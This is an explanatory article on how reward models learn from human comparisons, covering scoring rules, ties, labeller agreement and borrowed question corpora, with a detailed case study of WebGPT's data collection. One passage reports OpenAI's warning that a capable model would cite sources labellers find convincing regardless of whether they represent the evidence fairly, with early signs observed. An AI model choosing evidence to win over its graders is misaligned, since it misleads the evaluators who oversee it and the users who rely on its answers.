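# Building reward-model training data from existing question collections and human comparisons

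## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and why questions are borrowed

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number, the answer's score. It learns from comparisons in which a person, called a labeller, picks the better of two answers to the same question. Training adjusts the network until the picked answers tend to score higher. Labellers may be contractors, crowdworkers or experts. Researchers also call a labelled comparison a preference pair.

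The reward model grades attempts in place of a human labeller. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, receives a reward for each and shifts towards whatever earned more, and it needs far more attempts than anyone could grade by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced this problem when training systems on simulated robots and Atari games, where training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They fitted a reward model to a modest number of human judgements and used its rewards to train the system. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

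OpenAI then brought the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to written instructions of many kinds and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers use a finished reward model in two main ways. They can train a language model by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the scores are unreliable for answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They can also leave the language model unchanged, draw n answers from it and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n, rejection sampling or reranking. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization,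 skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so they can use the same data, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out.

### Why people compare answers instead of writing or scoring them

An alternative to collecting comparisons is to have people write good answers and train the model to imitate them. Developers do this as a first step, but the writers' skill limits what the model can learn. People can often recognise good work that they could not produce. For example, Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody could easily have demonstrated by steering its joints. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, carefully compared 180 human-written answers with samples from their own fine-tuned model and found that the samples were often competitive, so they moved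 their labelling effort towards comparisons.

The other alternative is to score each answer on a scale, say from 1 to 7. This requires all labellers to agree on what a 5 means and to keep to that meaning over time, whereas comparisons don't need a shared scale. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning, and Stiennon and colleagues also chose them over scores for their training data.

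Comparisons are not always quick. The 2017 contractors watched clips of one or two seconds and answered in three to five. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that comparing two long answers with web references took about 10 minutes on average, while writing an answer with a browser took 15. Those ten minutes yield little information, at most one bit for a choice between two answers, or about 1.6 bits if "equally good" is an option. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that comparisons may not be the most efficient signal and suggested that labellers could edit answers or write critiques of them.

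### The Bradley-Terry rule and its loss

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still describes it as the default objective for reward models. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

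The sigmoid converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict who wins. A gap of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. That measure, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

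loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picks B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. For a tie, the loss is usually the average of the two, 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 1.31 = 0.81.

| Score gap, A over B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the labeller picks A | Loss if the labeller picks B | Loss if the labeller calls a tie |
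|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.55 |

After each batch of comparisons, training changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Each label pushes on the pair's score gap with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the other answer being preferred. If A scores 1 point higher than B, a label for A widens the gap with strength 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with strength 0.73. If 73 labellers in 100 prefer A, these pushes cancel at a gap of 1. Disagreement between labellers is therefore useful, because it determines how far apart the scores should be. In practice most pairs get only one label or a few, so the network has to learn the proportions from many similar pairs.

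The reward model is usually a language model without its last layer, which predicts the next word. Stiennon and colleagues replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. After training, they shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

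The table also shows that a single labelling mistake can produce a large loss when the model is confident. At a gap of 10, one wrong click produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues limited this effect by assuming that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of either choice above 5% and the loss on a single label below 3.0.

The rule assumes that score gaps add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2, which means an 88% preference for A. But people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as one limit of the rule. It lists as another that a single score has to cover every quality, so a safe but unhelpful answer gets a compromise score. Touvron and colleagues handled the conflict between helpfulness and safety by training a separate reward model for each.

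### What to do with ties

Labellers often find two answers equally good. Counting a tie as an even split between the two answers goes back to the 2017 work, which also dropped pairs that the labeller could not compare at all. Nakano and colleagues did the same. The even split pulls the two scores together, since the loss for a tie is lowest when the scores are equal.

The rule cannot predict a tie because its two probabilities already add up to 1. Statisticians solved this in the 1960s and 1970s, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) revived two of their solutions for language models. In the simpler one, by Rao and Kupper, an answer must clear a threshold α to win: P(A wins) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) − α), and likewise for B. The remaining probability goes to a tie. If α is 0.69, two equally scored answers each win a third of the time and tie a third of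 the time. If A scores 1 point higher than B, A wins 58% of the time, B wins 16%, and they tie 27% (all three figures are rounded up).

Whether modelling ties is worth the effort depends on the data. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that the standard loss often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while a tie-aware loss keeps those gaps near zero. This is plausible for a model trained only on decided pairs, because nothing in that training pushes the scores of equal answers together. The evidence from text is weaker. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found benefits from modelling ties but had no human-labelled ties, citing the cost of collecting them.

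By contrast, Meta's Llama 2 team forbade ties. Labellers had to choose an answer, then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or say they were unsure). The team trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was clearer. The helpfulness reward model scored the labeller's choice higher on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones, which is close to chance. It seems a model can learn very little from a forced choice between near-equal answers.

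### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

When labellers disagree, the reward model has no single preference to learn, so careful projects measure the agreement rate, which is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. It was 72.6% for the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data. Projects differ on how to count a comparison that one person calls a tie and the other doesn't. Nakano and colleagues counted it as half an agreement.

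A raw rate can flatter. Two people tossing coins agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two labellers judge the same 100 pairs. Both choose the first answer on 45, both choose the second on 30, and they split on the other 25, so they agree 75% of the time. One labeller chose the first answer 55 times and the other 60 times. If they chose independently at those rates, they would agree on 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 51% of pairs. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.49, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

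Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. *WildFeedback* (2024) compared a GPT model with human labellers at spotting signs of user satisfaction in chats. Accuracy was 91.7%, but kappa was only 0.685. Judging from the precision and recall, about 16% of the items contained such a sign, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 84% of the time.

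Correcting for chance also makes different set-ups comparable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of their choices, compared with 73% among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers a year later. But the earlier choices were among four texts, where guessing gives 25% agreement. Assuming that guesses are spread evenly across the options, the corrected figures are 0.47 and 0.46.

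For graded labels, such as "better" and "much better", weighted kappa gives more weight to larger disagreements. A disagreement between "A much better" and "A better" counts for little, while one between "A much better" and "B much better" counts heavily.

How often labellers agree depends on the score gap. On a pair where 73% of labellers prefer A, two random labellers agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Even a perfect reward model would match a single label only 73% of the time, so an accuracy between 70% and 80% can be close to the best possible.

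### Where the questions come from

All of this presupposes questions for the models to answer. Developers have three places to get them, and InstructGPT used two.

The most relevant questions are those that users ask a running service, but to collect them a company needs the service, the users and their permission. OpenAI took prompts only from its Playground, a web page for trying out models. It left out customers who had built products on the model because consent was easier to obtain in the Playground, where a notice appeared each time a user switched to an InstructGPT model. Companies rarely share this kind of data.

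User traffic could not supply the first prompts either, because people do not send instructions to a model that cannot follow them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore paid labellers to write some. The labellers wrote three kinds: arbitrary tasks, which they were asked to vary; instructions with several worked examples; and prompts based on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Another labeller first made those descriptions vaguer to protect the applicants. These prompts trained the first InstructGPT model, which went into beta in early 2021 and began to attract prompts from customers. In the end, customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, and labellers wrote the other 6,623.

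Invented questions take labellers time to write, and they may not look like real ones. In the data for InstructGPT's supervised stage, the median labeller-written prompt was 324 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and the median customer prompt was 67, though worked examples in the labellers' prompts account for some of the difference. Meta used invented prompts on a far larger scale. Its labellers wrote a prompt before each comparison, and the company collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

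The remaining option is to borrow a question corpus that somebody gathered earlier for another purpose. Such a corpus is available immediately and costs little or nothing, and many contain questions that real people wanted answered. Borrowing may be the only realistic choice for a university group with no product. Even OpenAI borrowed most of its questions for WebGPT from Reddit.

Researchers who borrow questions lose control over what the questions are about and whether they stay available. Ouyang and colleagues argued that public language datasets do not reflect how people use their models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large compilations of these datasets, FLAN and T0, and labellers significantly preferred InstructGPT to both resulting models. But FLAN and T0 also provide the answers to imitate, so that test does not isolate the effect of the questions. As for availability, Hugging Face's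 *Dataset Card for ELI5* now marks that corpus as defunct because Reddit changed the terms of access to its data.

### The corpora that recur

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) contains 272,000 questions posted to the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" up to July 2018. Each question and at least one of its answers had a net score of two or more votes. The questions average 42 words, and most are why or how questions.

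Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from searches that people typed into Google. They took queries of eight words or more that several users had issued within a short time, kept those that looked like questions, and required a Wikipedia page among the top five results. The training set has 307,373 examples. Labellers still rejected 14% of them as bad questions, for instance because they were ambiguous or asked for an opinion.

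*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. The typical answer is a name or a couple of words.

The other two are chat logs, the kind of source from which NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets later drew prompts. ShareGPT began as Eccleston's *ShareGPT*, a browser extension for sharing links to ChatGPT conversations. Other people then scraped the shared conversations, about 90,000 of them according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, before the interface they used shut down. Users who shared a link to a conversation had not agreed to its use in training a model. People still collect shared conversations this way. Hugging Face's *sharetrawl*, last updated in September 2026, holds 244,484 publicly shared conversations from nine platforms, and its terms require anyone using the dataset to delete any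 conversations that the maintainers later remove.

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to anyone who first agreed, on two successive screens, to have their conversations collected and shared. The first full release has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The GPT-4 service had to close from July to October 2023 for lack of budget.

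The users who consented were not typical. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of first prompts were requests for writing help or creative work, and automatic filters flagged more than 10% of user messages as toxic. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that a free service with no login may attract sensitive or forbidden requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that a small group of heavy users dominates, and that some people shared personal details despite having agreed to publication. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but its daily traffic shows huge spikes towards the end, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only the conversations from before September 2024.

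### What bootstrapping means

Each of these corpora came with answers: Reddit replies, Wikipedia passages or ChatGPT's responses. Bootstrapping, as the word is used here, takes only the questions from a corpus. Language models write new answers, and people label them. A reward model trained on the labels then helps to produce a better language model, which writes the answers for the next round. In statistics, bootstrapping means resampling data. Developers also use the word for other ways of getting started. Touvron and colleagues, for example, "bootstrapped" with public preference data, including its labels, while they were still collecting their own comparisons.

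New rounds need new answers because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it trained on. As the language model improves, its answers change, and the old comparisons become less useful for judging them. Touvron and colleagues collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered fresh ones on the latest model before each new round of tuning, because they expected the reward model's accuracy to fall quickly without them. Other projects followed this cycle less strictly. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models trained only by imitation, with some from models already trained against a reward model.

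The work itself follows much the same order from one dataset to the next:

1. Choose the questions, from users, labellers or a corpus.
2. Clean them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI removed prompts containing personal information, dropped near-duplicates that began with the same long passage, and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one organisation.
3. Generate answers, at least two per question. Meta drew each pair from two different versions of its model, with different settings for randomness, so that the labeller had a real difference to judge.
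4. Compare them under written instructions, which decide what "better" means. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.
5. Check the labellers. OpenAI screened candidates for InstructGPT partly on whether they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft cut-off at 75%.
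6. Aggregate, where several people judged the same pair, by a vote, an average or some other rule.
7. Train the reward model, holding back some comparisons to test it. Meta set aside 1,000 from each batch and went through the rest only once, because longer training led the model to overfit, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones.

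## WebGPT: how 21,548 comparisons were collected

WebGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2021 to search the web before answering questions. It used a text-only browser, copied out passages, and wrote an answer of about a paragraph that cited them. Nakano and colleagues trained it with 6,209 demonstrations, in which people used the same browser to answer questions, and 21,548 comparisons between two finished answers. They used the comparisons to train a reward model, which then picked the best of up to 64 answers. People preferred the answers it picked to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

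The team published most of the comparisons and a long account of how they collected them, so an outsider can trace a single comparison from Reddit post to training label. A convenient example is a question that the team drew at random from ELI5 and printed with its answers, in which a Reddit user asked why people had decided that certain words were "bad" and unfit for social settings.

### Choosing and cleaning the questions

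Nearly 98% of the comparisons used ELI5 questions. Nakano and colleagues added a few from elsewhere for variety and to experiment with.

| Source | What the questions are | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | Reddit posts asking for an explanation | 5,711 | 21,068 |
| ELI5 fact-check | Requests to check each claim in a model's answer to an ELI5 question | 67 | 185 |
| TriviaQA | Short questions from trivia websites | 143 | 134 |
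| ARC, "Challenge" part | Harder school science questions | 43 | 84 |
| ARC, "Easy" part | Easier school science questions | 83 | 77 |
| Hand-written | Questions from people trying out the model | 162 | 0 |
| Total | | 6,209 | 21,548 |

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is a multiple-choice test, so WebGPT put the lettered options below each question. Only 480 of the 21,548 comparisons came from outside ELI5, so they can't have had much influence on the reward model. In practice, it learned what people like in answers to questions from that one Reddit forum.

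The team joined each Reddit post's title to its body, if there was one, with a blank line between them. They threw out posts titled "[deleted by user]" and ignored bodies that contained only "[deleted]" or "[removed]". They kept web addresses in full instead of replacing them with a placeholder.

The last cleaning step dealt with titles that aren't questions. On a forum called "Explain Like I'm Five", people understand the single word "gravity" as a request for an explanation. Outside the forum it makes little sense, so the team's program changed it to "Explain: gravity". The program left a post alone if it contained a question mark or any word from a long list, including "why", "how", "is" and "should". This test is crude, since a title like "the way magnets are made" would count as a question because of the word "are". But a missed prefix does little harm, because a reader can still guess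 what the poster wanted.

None of these steps checks whether a question is sensible or has an answer. The team left that to the model, which could mark a question as nonsensical or controversial and stop, and to the labellers, who could flag the question.

The team also used non-overlapping sets of questions for the demonstrations, the reward model's comparisons and the reinforcement learning runs. Overlap would have let a model do well on a question by remembering it from an earlier stage. A large existing corpus makes this separation easy. The demonstrations and comparisons together used at most 26,779 of ELI5's 272,000 questions, about a tenth. Fan and colleagues had also set aside 25,000 of the questions for testing and 10,000 for validation, choosing ones with no close match in wording elsewhere in the corpus. The WebGPT team took their final evaluation questions from that test set.

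### Stopping the model from copying Reddit

Reddit users had already answered the reused questions in public, so a model with a browser could search for a question, find the original thread and copy the top reply. Labellers would then have compared Reddit answers without knowing it.

Nakano and colleagues built two filters into the browser. The first removed every search result and link that led to reddit.com or quora.com. The second blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question, or with the Reddit answer when the team had supplied one, and showed an error message instead. This catches copies of a thread on other sites. The question about bad words is 16 words long, so it contains seven ten-word sequences, and the filter would block a page that contained any one of them.

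A question of nine words or fewer contains no ten-word run, so the two guards would miss a copied thread unless it matched a supplied answer. They would also miss a page that paraphrased the Reddit answer. But word-for-word copying was the main danger, and together the guards should have prevented it for most questions.

### Writing the answers

At each browsing step, the model received a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and its past actions. It had no other memory between steps. It replied with a single command to search, follow a link, find some text, scroll, go back or quote a passage. When it quoted a passage, the browser saved the extract with the page's title and domain.

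Browsing continued until the model ended it or reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its quotes. If the model had saved at least one quote, it then received the question and the quotes and wrote its answer.

For the question about bad words, the largest model saved five extracts: three from one Vermont Public Radio page, one from a University of Virginia news site and one from the language-learning company Babbel. Its answer, which cites only two of the radio extracts, is that each word has its own history, that bad words tend to concern things like bathroom functions or insults about religion and skin colour, and that people often use them when they feel strong emotions.

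The answers that labellers compared came from models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, but mostly from the largest. Some models were trained only to imitate the demonstrations, while others also used reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and settings varied. Nakano and colleagues describe the mixture as ad hoc. They had collected many of the comparisons to evaluate their models, for example to choose between settings, and didn't want to waste them. So they pooled all the comparisons, trained the final reward models on about 16,000 and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

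Each comparison took ten minutes, so using it twice saved a lot of time. However, nobody had chosen the pairs for their value in training a reward model. Tests of two settings of the same model often pair similar answers, and labellers may be unable to say which is better.

Ties were common. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed data they had obtained from the WebGPT team. Of 17,598 comparisons between two model answers, 4,533 (26%) were ties. The share was 16% (124 of 761) when one of the answers was a human demonstrator's, which fits the idea that similar answers produce more ties. A share of 26% is not unusual. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with three-way preferences, reports that 29.4% of the votes were ties in one released set from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers.

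### The seven steps of a comparison

Labellers received a video, a long instruction document and a purpose-built web page. The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or nobody should answer it. A flag ends the comparison.
2. Read one answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are, for those that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well it is supported and how relevant it is to the question.
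5. Do the same for the other answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and give a final rating for overall usefulness.

Each rating in the last two steps used a five-point scale: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better".

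Comparing two answers takes a lot of reading. In the WebGPT data that Xu and colleagues measured, a question averaged 35 words, a model's answer 137 and its quotes 328. A question and two answers with their quotes therefore total about 965 words, roughly two-thirds of them in the quotes.

For most of the project, labellers had to complete every step for a tenth of comparisons, and for the rest they only had to give the final rating.

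Labellers could skip straight to the end nine times in ten, although they took ten minutes on average, which suggests that many did more than that. Late in the project, Nakano and colleagues made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory for every comparison. They also removed the flags from the first step because they felt that labellers were overusing them. Each flag meant losing a comparison, and too many flags would have left fewer awkward questions in the data.

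### What "better" meant

The final rating asked how useful each answer would be to the person who had posed the question. Labellers were free to use their own judgement, but the instructions gave them a rough order of priority:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it adds other helpful information, even if that doesn't answer the question directly
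4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains, which could count for more in extreme cases.

WebGPT deliberately left simplicity off the list of criteria for a good answer, although it took questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum where people go for simple explanations.

The top priority, unsupported information, probably decided few comparisons. In comparisons between a model's answer and a demonstrator's, Xu and colleagues found that labellers rated the two answers on unsupported information 590 times but picked a winner only 149 times, or 25%. They picked a winner on coherence in 65% of cases and overall in 84%, so something lower on the list must have decided most of these comparisons. In 50 of the optional comments left with the ratings, Xu and colleagues found that the most common deciding reason was how easy the answer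 was to follow.

These figures come from pairs in which a person wrote one of the answers. Pairs of model answers may have differed more in how well their claims were supported. But the reward model learned only from the final ratings, so it probably learned a good deal about readability.

### Checking support instead of truth

Labellers judged whether each claim was supported, either by a reliable reference or as common knowledge, without doing research of their own. Finding out whether a claim is true can take expertise and a long search, and two careful people may still disagree. Comparing a claim with a quoted passage is quicker and leaves less room for opinion. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of WebGPT that it had the model cite sources to make the labellers' task manageable and the labels less noisy.

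The method worked as intended when one labeller caught a mistake that any careful reader could find without knowing chemistry. An answer had called pi bonds the weakest type of chemical bond, and the labeller objected that its sources described them only as weaker than sigma bonds.

The method fails when a trusted source is wrong, as in the demonstrator's answer to the question about bad words. The demonstrator wrote that racist comparisons of Black people to apes date back "hundreds of centuries", which would be at least 20,000 years, long before writing existed. The phrase comes directly from the quoted dictionary.com page, so a labeller who trusts that site should mark the claim as supported.

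Experts pay more attention to factual accuracy. Xu and colleagues hired people with degrees in seven fields, including biology and economics, to compare other long answers and explain their choices. A sample of 50 expert explanations mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, compared with 20 times in the 50 comments from WebGPT's labellers. Part of that gap may be due to length, since the experts had to explain their choices and wrote about three times as much. They also judged different questions. The experts took 15 to 30 minutes on each question, so using only experts would have produced far fewer comparisons in the same time.

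Checking support also requires instructions on which sources are reliable and which claims are too obvious to need a source. OpenAI called these difficult judgement calls and did not think the model had picked up much of the nuance. It also warned that a capable enough model would choose sources that labellers find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly, and reported early signs of this.

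Nakano and colleagues did ask for fact-checking in one evaluation, which compared WebGPT's answers with the top-voted Reddit replies. Reddit replies rarely cite anything, so they removed the references from WebGPT's answers. They hired new evaluators, gave them about a page of instructions and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious.

### Hiring and checking the labellers

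Most of the labellers had at least an undergraduate degree. Each began with a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the trial work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeller, which let them track how often each labeller agreed with them and with the other labellers. An agreement rate measured on 100 comparisons has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is precise enough to identify a careless labeller but not to rank the good ones.

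By the end, labellers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. A comparison that only one of the two people called a tie counted as half an agreement. Stiennon and colleagues, whose procedure for summaries was the model for much of this work, instead excluded from their agreement rate any comparison that either person called a tie.

The way ties are counted can shift the agreement rate by several points. Suppose two labellers judge 100 pairs. On 60 pairs both pick a winner, and they pick the same one 48 times. On 30 pairs only one of them calls a tie, and on the other 10 both do. Counting a tie by only one labeller as half an agreement and a shared tie as a full one gives a rate of 48 + 15 + 10 = 73%. Leaving out all pairs with ties gives 48 out of 60, or 80%. In this invented example each labeller calls a tie on a quarter of the pairs, much as WebGPT's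 did. So WebGPT's labellers may well have agreed more often than those of Stiennon and colleagues when both labellers had a preference, even though the reported rates are almost identical, at 73% for WebGPT and 72% for Stiennon and colleagues.

Outside the shared set, a comparison normally had one labeller, so nobody else could correct a mistake. In earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still collected one label for most pairs because they preferred to have more pairs. If WebGPT had used three labellers on every pair, the same hours would have covered about 7,200 pairs instead of 21,548.

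### The people and the hours

Nakano and colleagues began with 10 freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace, and then brought in 46 people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. The Upwork group produced about 25% of the data (demonstrations and comparisons combined), and the Surge AI group produced about 75%. Five of the 56 people produced about half of the data.

At ten minutes each, 21,548 comparisons take roughly 3,600 hours, or 90 working weeks of 40 hours. The demonstrations, at 15 minutes each, add another 1,550 hours. The five busiest people produced half the data. If they also worked half the hours, each worked a little over 500 hours, or about 13 full weeks, and the other 51 people averaged around 50 hours.

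Relying heavily on a few people gives them practice and lets the researchers get to know their work, but it also gives their individual tastes a lot of weight. If one of the five liked long answers, that preference could affect a tenth of the training data, and the researchers couldn't tell from the labels alone whether everybody shared it.

OpenAI paid by the hour rather than by the task, which removed the most obvious reason to rush. The team also surveyed everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks, once about the demonstrations and twice about the comparisons, and received 41 sets of ratings. The vast majority of respondents enjoyed the work, thought the pay was fair and were glad to have done it, though a significant minority found it repetitive. The results probably overstate satisfaction somewhat, because people who quit early were not asked and some of those who stayed answered more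 than once. One of the open questions asked whether labellers had found any shortcuts to work faster, which was useful to ask because most of the steps are optional.

### From five options to three labels

To train the final reward models, Nakano and colleagues used only the labellers' final rating for each comparison and discarded its strength, so "A much better" and "A better" became the same label. They treated "Equally good" as a 50/50 label. They did not use the trust ratings, the marked claims or the separate ratings for support and coherence.

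The team trained the reward model to predict some of the other annotations alongside the final choice, hoping that the reasons behind a choice would help it predict the choice itself. Accuracy did not improve significantly. They still considered the idea promising, and the test had limited data because labellers could leave out most of those annotations 90% of the time. The detailed steps may also have helped by making labellers read closely before they gave the final rating.

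The ties may not have been useful either. When Xu and colleagues trained their own models on the WebGPT comparisons, they found no benefit from including ties and dropped them. Their models were far smaller than OpenAI's largest, so the result may not apply to the original reward model.

### The released file

At the end of the project, Nakano and colleagues released all 19,578 comparisons that they had marked as suitable for training a reward model, about 9% fewer than they had collected. Each comparison is a pair of records, one per answer, and each record has five fields. The table shows these fields for the question about bad words. The two answers are the ones the team printed, but the scores are invented.

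| Field | Contents | The model's answer | The demonstrator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Text, source dataset and ID number | Why are certain words "bad"? (ELI5) | The same |
| Quotes | Extracts, each with its page title and domain | Five extracts from three sites | Three extracts from two sites |
| Answer | The finished text | General types of bad word, and their link to emotion | Legal views of harmful speech, and the history of two slurs |
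| Tokens | Question and quotes, shortened if necessary, then the answer, all as token numbers | Input for the reward model | Input for the reward model |
| Score | Strength of preference, from −1 to 1; the two scores add up to 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The score field records the strength of each preference, which the team didn't use in its own training but other researchers can. No field identifies who made each comparison, so researchers can't check from the file how much the five busiest labellers shaped the data. The file also doesn't record which model wrote each answer.

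Suppose the labeller chose "A better", where A is the model's answer, because it addresses the core question more directly and its main claims match its quotes. The score of 0.5 is positive, so the training label is simply "A preferred".

The reward model scores each answer separately, given the question and that answer's quotes. If the model's answer scores 1.2 and the demonstrator's scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the model's answer is sigmoid(0.8), or 69%. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Training then widens the gap, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 − 0.69, or 0.31.

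If the labeller had chosen "A much better", the scores in the file might be 1 and −1, but the loss would still be 0.37. "Equally good" would give a loss of 0.77, and "B better" 1.17.

The largest reward model went once through its training set of about 16,000 comparisons, each of which took about ten minutes to judge. Training used batches of 32, so the network was updated roughly 500 times.

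## WebGPT: what the reward model gained from the comparisons

WebGPT's reward model, trained on about 16,000 comparisons, contributed most at the last step, when it chose among 64 answers to each question. The largest language model produced each answer in a separate browsing session.

The 56% preference for the reward model's choices over the demonstrators' answers is only a small lead, because Nakano and colleagues counted each tie as half a win. If 16% of the pairs were ties, the share that Xu and colleagues found in such comparisons, then WebGPT's answer was preferred in 48% of pairs and the demonstrator's in 36%. But imitation alone would probably not have produced even this lead, because a model trained only to copy its demonstrators should at best match them, unless it happens to avoid some of their mistakes.

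Taking the reward model away gives a more direct measure of what it added. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the imitation-only model 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry rule converts each of these percentages into a score gap:

| First answer | Second answer | Preference for the first | Equivalent score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | Demonstrator's | 56% | 0.24 |
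| Best-of-64 | Top-voted Reddit reply | 69% | 0.80 |
| Best-of-64 | Imitation-only model's | 68% | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation-only model's | 58% | 0.32 |

If score gaps add up, as the rule assumes, the imitation-only model scored about 0.51 below the demonstrators and would have won only 37% of pairs against them. This rough estimate suggests that the comparisons turned a model clearly worse than the people it copied into one slightly better than them.

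### The comparison with Reddit

Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56% result than on the 69% preference over Reddit's top-voted replies, though the 69% looks stronger. An earlier system's answers were preferred over the same kind of reply only 23% of the time, but that system used far less computing power.

The Reddit test used new evaluators, short instructions and answers stripped of citations to address two concerns. WebGPT's detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers want, and anyone who saw citations would know which answer came from WebGPT. The evaluators judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which was more useful overall.

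These precautions also created problems. Accuracy is hard to judge without references, even with a search engine. The evaluators received so little instruction that their criteria are unknown. WebGPT's style still differed from a Reddit user's, so evaluators could often have guessed which answer was WebGPT's. Some Reddit replies also relied on links, which the team had told evaluators not to open.

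Reddit users weren't trying to meet the same standard, either, and many questions attract only a few low-effort replies. For the question about why certain words are "bad", the top reply mostly recommends a podcast about swearing, which a well-sourced paragraph should easily beat. The demonstrators used the same browser and followed very similar criteria, so the comparison with them, which produced the 56% figure, is a fairer test.

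### Why choosing among answers beat reinforcement learning

Nakano and colleagues also used the reward model for reinforcement learning, with ELI5 supplying 90% of the questions and TriviaQA the other 10%. People preferred the resulting model to the imitation-only model 58% of the time, well short of the 68% for best-of-64. Both methods used the same reward model, and the team offered four possible reasons for the gap:

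- Best-of-64 makes 64 attempts at each question, and the extra computing may help in itself.
- The web is unpredictable. A model that makes many attempts can visit many more sites, and the reward model can judge what it found afterwards.
- Most of the comparisons came from imitation-only models and best-of-n. The reward model may therefore have been more reliable on the answers that best-of-n produces than on those that reinforcement learning produces.
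- Reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, while best-of-n has almost none.

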